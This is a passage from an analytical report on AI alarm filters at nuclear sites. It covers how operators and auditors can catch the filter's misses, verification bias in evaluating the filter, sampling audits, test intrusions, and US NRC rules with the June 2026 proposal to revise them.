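Ideally, an operator notices a filter miss in time for the guards to stop the intruder. An operator may also notice it later, perhaps when looking back over recent alarms after a second sensor responds. Failing that, an auditor (anyone who reviews old alarms to check the filter) may find it days or months later. That is too late to stop the intruder, but engineers can use the audit to correct the filter before the next intrusion.

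| Design | Operator, in time to act | Operator, afterwards | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | No | Only if the console can bring back hidden alarms | Only if the site stores hidden alarms and their video |
| Ranking | Yes if the list is short, often not in a storm | Yes, if the alarm stays on the list | Yes, but with no recorded cause if nobody opened the alarm |
| Graded display | Yes, if the operator opens the alarm despite its label | Yes, among the alarms that came just before and after | Yes, but with no recorded cause if nobody opened the alarm |

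Under suppression, the operator never sees the alarm caused by the person who scored 15 on the earlier list of six. A sensor further in may detect the same person, but the operator would have received that second alarm anyway. If the console can bring back hidden alarms, an operator who sees someone at an inner door can find out where that person crossed the fence and whether anyone else did. An auditor needs the time, place, score and video of each hidden alarm, so the site has to store them deliberately. DMA's contact switch sends none of this to the console, so another part of the system would have to store it.

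With ranking, the operator opens the alarm for the same intruder later than if alarms were listed in order of arrival, and in a storm perhaps only after the intruder has moved on. The alarm is still on the list when the weather clears, unless the console deletes old alarms or the operator closes the remaining ones in bulk. An auditor can see the alarm's score, when it arrived and when someone opened it. If nobody opened it, the auditor has to work out from the recording what caused it.

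A graded display lists alarms in order of arrival, so the person's alarm stays second and only its label can delay the operator. The label may be enough to cause a delay, since most of the Berlin students with four-stage alarms ignored the yellow warnings. This design makes it easiest to review events afterwards, because the order of arrival preserves an intruder's path. An auditor can also count how many "unlikely" alarms operators closed without opening the video, which helps to separate the filter's errors from the operators'.

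### Verification bias

A site would normally judge its filter by comparing the scores with the causes that operators recorded. This comparison is misleading if operators assess only the alarms that scored high. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which occurs when doctors follow up mainly the patients who test positive and so rarely find the ones the test missed. The hospital evaluation that did not re-examine the AI's negative scans had this weakness.

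Suppose 100 people set off alarms, and the filter gives 80 of them a high score and 20 a low one. If the system suppresses low-scoring alarms, operators assess only the 80. Their records then include only people the filter caught, so its detection rate appears to be 100 percent when it is actually 80 percent. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct the figure.

Ranking and graded displays suffer a weaker form of the same bias when operators leave low-scoring alarms unassessed. Let H be the true share of people who score high. If operators assess every high-scoring alarm and a random fraction f of the low-scoring ones, then:

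apparent detection rate = H / (H + f × (1 − H))

| Low-scoring alarms assessed | People in the record | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (suppression) | 80 | 100% |
| 10% | 82 | 98% |
| 25% | 85 | 94% |
| 50% | 90 | 89% |
| All | 100 | 80% |

The 25 percent row is close to the rate at which Bustamante and Bliss's students seem to have checked yellow alarms. Statisticians can correct such a figure if they know f. At 25 percent, each low-scoring person in the record stands for four, so the five in the table imply the true 20. But the correction requires alarms to be chosen for checking at random, and operators do not choose them that way. During a storm, an operator working down a ranked list may never reach the lowest scores. If so, f is zero for those alarms, as it is under suppression, and no correction is possible.

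Labels can also bias the causes that operators record. An operator who sees a dark shape in the video for an alarm marked "unlikely" is more likely to record it as an animal. The record then agrees with the filter partly because the filter influenced it. An auditor can avoid this by judging the video before looking at the score.

Retraining the filter on a biased record can preserve its errors or make them worse. Suppose 50 people crawl past a sensor, and small differences in the signal put 20 of them above the threshold and 30 below. Operators see the 20 and record them as people. If engineers assume the 30 hidden alarms were harmless, the training data will contain 50 very similar signals with only 20 labelled as people. A classifier that can detect the small differences will learn to divide crawlers the same way. A classifier that can't detect them will give every crawler about a 40 percent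 probability of being a person, and with a threshold of 50 percent it will hide them all. Leaving the hidden alarms out of the training data avoids the false labels, but the filter still gets no examples of the crawlers it missed.

Hospitals can often discover what a test missed because the disease appears later, as lung cancers did in the English X-ray trial. Nuclear sites lack this check, because staff may never learn about a person who crosses a fence unnoticed and leaves again.

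### A sampling audit

The simplest remedy is to check some hidden alarms at random. Suppose that a filter hides 1,000 alarms a day, that a real person caused one in 10,000 of them, and that an auditor watches the video of 20 each day. The filter then hides one person every ten days on average. Each check has a one in 10,000 chance of finding such a person, so:

expected wait for the first find = 10,000 / 20 = 500 days

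By then the filter will have hidden about 50 people. The audit has an even chance of finding someone within about 350 days, and about a 5 percent chance of finding nobody in the first four years.

A year in which the checks find no one is therefore weak reassurance, because the chance of that is 48 percent even though the filter hides about 36 people a year. By a common rule of thumb, if n random checks find nothing, the true share of misses is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For a year's 7,300 checks, that limit is about one in 2,400, so the filter could be hiding as many as 150 people a year.

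At 45 seconds each, 20 checks take 15 minutes a day. To expect to find one person every 30 days, the auditor would have to make about 333 checks a day, which takes more than four hours. Nearly all the people found would be workers or guards. If one in 500 were an attacker, as in the earlier example, the expected wait for the first attacker would be nearly 700 years at 20 checks a day. The audit is still useful, because a guard whom the filter scores low can reveal a weakness that would also affect how it scores an attacker.

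Auditors can find misses faster by focusing on scores just below the threshold. Suppose half of the hidden people are in the top tenth of the hidden scores. Taking all 20 checks from that tenth would cut the expected wait to 100 days, but auditors would never find the other half, whom the filter misjudges most badly. Taking ten checks from the top tenth and ten from the rest gives an expected wait of 180 days and covers the full range of hidden scores.

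### Test intrusions and old alarm records

Planned test intrusions reveal misses much faster than the random audit, because the site knows a person was there. The main US rule on security at nuclear power plants is 10 CFR 73.55, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. It already requires plants to test each intrusion alarm at least once every seven days. If testers walked through each of 17 zones once a week, they would make 884 crossings a year. A filter that hid 5 percent of them would produce about 44 known misses a year, while the random audit would find fewer than one on average.

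However, the weekly test only has to show that the alarm works, and a tester who walks upright on a dry morning reveals little about how the filter scores someone crawling in the rain. To test the filter, a site would have to vary the testers' movements, run tests in different weather, and send the signals through the filter to the console. Even then, the tests would cover only the kinds of intrusion the testers had thought of. Random audits are still necessary because they can turn up other kinds.

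Unannounced tests would also show whether operators open low-scoring alarms, and would occasionally put an alarm caused by a real person in a band that otherwise contains only those caused by wind and animals. Speed warns of the prevalence effect, in which people who rarely see a real target become more likely to miss one. In an alarm station, this could lead operators to dismiss alarms without judging them properly.

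A site that adds a filter to existing sensors can also test it on past alarms. If the operators assessed every alarm and recorded its cause, and the site kept the sensor signals, engineers can run those signals through the filter to see which alarms it would have hidden. A site with 200 alarms a day collects 73,000 in a year. If people caused one in 200, the record contains 365 such alarms, and a filter that hides 5 percent of them would have hidden about 18. The record still contains the operators' mistakes, but the filter had no influence on them.

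Sensors and surroundings change, so such a record goes out of date. The site could refresh it by showing every alarm on a few randomly chosen days a year, much as the English hospitals switched AI ranking on and off by the day. With 1,000 extra alarms, each of these days would take about 12.5 more hours of operator time.

### What counts as an alarm under the US rule

Paragraph (i) of the Code of Federal Regulations section covers detection and assessment. Intrusion detection equipment must "annunciate", or announce alarms by sight and sound, in at least two continuously staffed alarm stations. The plant must "assess and initiate response to all alarms" in line with its security plans and procedures. Operators in both stations must know how the plant finally resolved every alarm. The plant must also keep a record of all annunciations and of each alarm's cause and resolution.

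These duties clearly apply to ranking and graded displays, because every alarm on the operator's list has annunciated. The plant must assess each alarm and record its cause, whatever its rank or label, so operators may not leave an alarm unassessed because it is labeled "unlikely". Full compliance would also remove the verification bias that comes from unassessed alarms. Paragraph (i) sets no deadline for assessment, but it requires systems to support a timely response, and an operator with a 45-minute backlog could hardly respond in time.

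Suppression is harder to judge because paragraph (i) does not define "alarm". A sensor signal that a filter stops before annunciation may or may not count as an alarm.

On a narrow reading, the signal is not an alarm. The record must cover "all alarm annunciations", which suggests that the drafters meant what reaches the console. A filter such as DMA would be part of the detection equipment, like a sensor's own settings, and only its output would be an alarm. The plant would then have no duty to assess or record anything the filter rejected. It might also have no video for an auditor to examine, since the rule requires recordings only from before and after each annunciation.

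On a broad reading, the sensor raises the alarm, and the equipment must then announce it. The rule refers to the "annunciation of an alarm", which treats the alarm and its announcement as separate. The duties to assess alarms and know their disposition apply to "all alarms", not only to those announced. The rule also forbids an operator to change the status of a detection point unless the operator in the other station knows and agrees. A filter that discards a sensor's signal has a similar effect without either operator knowing.

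On this reading, a plant that hid 1,000 alarms a day would still have to assess them all. It could argue that the filter assesses them, because the rule places the duty on the plant's licensee and does not explicitly require a person to judge each alarm. But operators in both stations would have to know what happened to every hidden alarm, and the plant would have to record each alarm's cause, which a low score alone does not identify.

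The narrow reading is reasonable for a new perimeter, but the broad reading is more convincing when a plant adds a filter to existing sensors. Under the narrow reading, the kinds of signals that operators assessed and recorded last year would no longer be recorded, just because the plant had installed new software. Horowitz expects a plant relying on DMA to need special approval, so depending on the narrow reading without asking the NRC would be risky.

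The rule lets the NRC approve an alternative measure if the plant shows that the measure protects at least as well as the requirement it replaces. A plant applying to hide alarms could support its case with a log of hidden alarms, audit results and a record of test intrusions.

The IAEA's guidance somewhat supports both ranking, since it mentions sorting alarms by importance, and suppression, since it recommends AND gates. Neither point shows what a site should keep of the alarms a classifier rejects.

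### What the NRC proposed in June 2026

On 26 June, the NRC (2026) proposed rewriting all of section 73.55 to replace many detailed requirements with performance criteria. Several changes would affect whether anyone could find a filter's misses.

| Requirement | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment annunciates in two staffed alarm stations | Yes | Yes |
| Annunciation is both visible and audible | Yes | Not stated |
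| Plant assesses and responds to all alarms | Yes | Not stated |
| Operators in both stations know the final disposition of all alarms | Yes | Yes |
| Plant records all annunciations, causes and dispositions | Yes | Not stated |
| Recorded video covers the time before and after each annunciation | Yes | Yes |
| Plant tests each intrusion alarm | At least every seven days | At intervals the plant sets in advance |
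| Independent reviewers check each part of the security programme | At least every 24 months | As often as its importance to safety warrants |

Operators might notice little difference, because they could not know the final disposition of an alarm that nobody had assessed, and the proposal still requires alarm stations to be able to assess alarms. An auditor could lose much more, because if a plant stopped recording causes, engineers would have no confirmed cases from daily operation to measure the filter's misses or retrain it. The plant would also stop adding to the old records that let a site test a new filter before installing it.

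A plant could keep the record voluntarily, and the NRC would still examine security measures when it reviews new applicants' plans and inspects existing plants. In the detection and assessment part of its explanation, the NRC discusses surveillance and lighting but gives no reason for dropping the alarm record. The proposal also leaves open whether a signal stopped before annunciation counts as an alarm.

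The proposal would exempt a plant from the rest of section 73.55, including these duties, if it could show that no attack of the kind it must guard against would release radiation above set dose limits. The plant would have to show this without relying on detection, guards or action by its operators. Some small reactors might qualify, and paragraph (i) would then not require them to have an alarm station.

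The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November as the date for the final rule. By September the date had moved to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its rules. On 28 October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order. Plants must follow the current text until a final version takes effect.

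### Mixed designs

A site can keep low-scoring alarms off the main list and still let people find them. The easiest way is to log every hidden alarm with its score and video, mainly for auditors, and to show the operator a running count for each zone. With 1,000 hidden alarms a day spread evenly over 17 zones, each zone would have two or three an hour. One extra alarm from an intruder would not stand out, since an hour with four or more would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. But a count of 60 in one zone on a calm night would suggest a faulty sensor or filter.

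Someone could also review the hidden alarms later the same day, much as Sandia's KEEP/DEFER scheme postpones part of the work. Reviewing 1,000 hidden alarms at five seconds each would take about 83 minutes. The operator in the second alarm station might do this in quiet periods, provided it did not interfere with other duties. A review every hour could find an intruder who is still on the site, while one at the end of the day would mostly help engineers correct the filter. Either would reduce verification bias, although a five-second look will miss some people.

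Faint markers on the site map would give the operator a chance to act sooner. Each hidden alarm could appear as a small grey dot that makes no sound, needs no acknowledgement and fades after ten minutes. At 1,000 hidden alarms a day, about seven dots would be visible at a time. An operator is unlikely to notice one new dot, because people do badly at this kind of surveillance. The dots would help more once another alarm draws attention to a zone, because they could show the path that led there. A silent dot would not meet the current requirement for annunciation by both sight and sound. It might satisfy the proposed rule, which requires equipment to annunciate but does not specify how.

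The console could also look for such paths itself and show low-scoring alarms that occur close together. Suppose it shows an alarm when enough others have come from the same zone or a neighbouring one within the previous two minutes. The next table gives how many harmless alarms the console would show if they arrived independently and evenly across 17 zones. The storm has ten times as many alarms as a normal day.

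| Low-scoring alarms needed within two minutes | Shown on a normal day | Shown per hour in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 217 | 381 |
| 3 | 26 | 293 |
| 4 | 2 | 185 |

On a normal day, requiring three alarms adds only 26 alarms to the operator's list. It would reveal an intruder who sets off three sensors in quick succession, even if all three alarms score low, but an intruder who sets off only one or two would stay hidden. In a storm, all three versions of the rule would show far more than the 80 alarms an hour that one operator can assess. Real storms would probably be worse than the table suggests, because a gust sets off neighbouring sensors together.

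A stricter version could require the alarms to form a plausible route toward the site, as DMA does with radar and video hits. This would remove many wind-caused groups, though some would still look like a route by chance. Speed points out that an attacker may use bad weather as cover, so the site would have to test the rule in storms as well as on calm days.

The 20 randomly chosen alarms in the daily audit could instead appear on the operator's main list as they arrive, without being marked as rejected by the filter. They would take the same 15 minutes a day to assess. Each person whose alarm the filter rejected would have a 2 percent chance of appearing on the list in time for the guards to act, and the causes the operator records would be a random sample of what the filter hides. The operator would have to assess these alarms during storms too, or the sample would leave out the conditions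 in which the filter may make the most mistakes.
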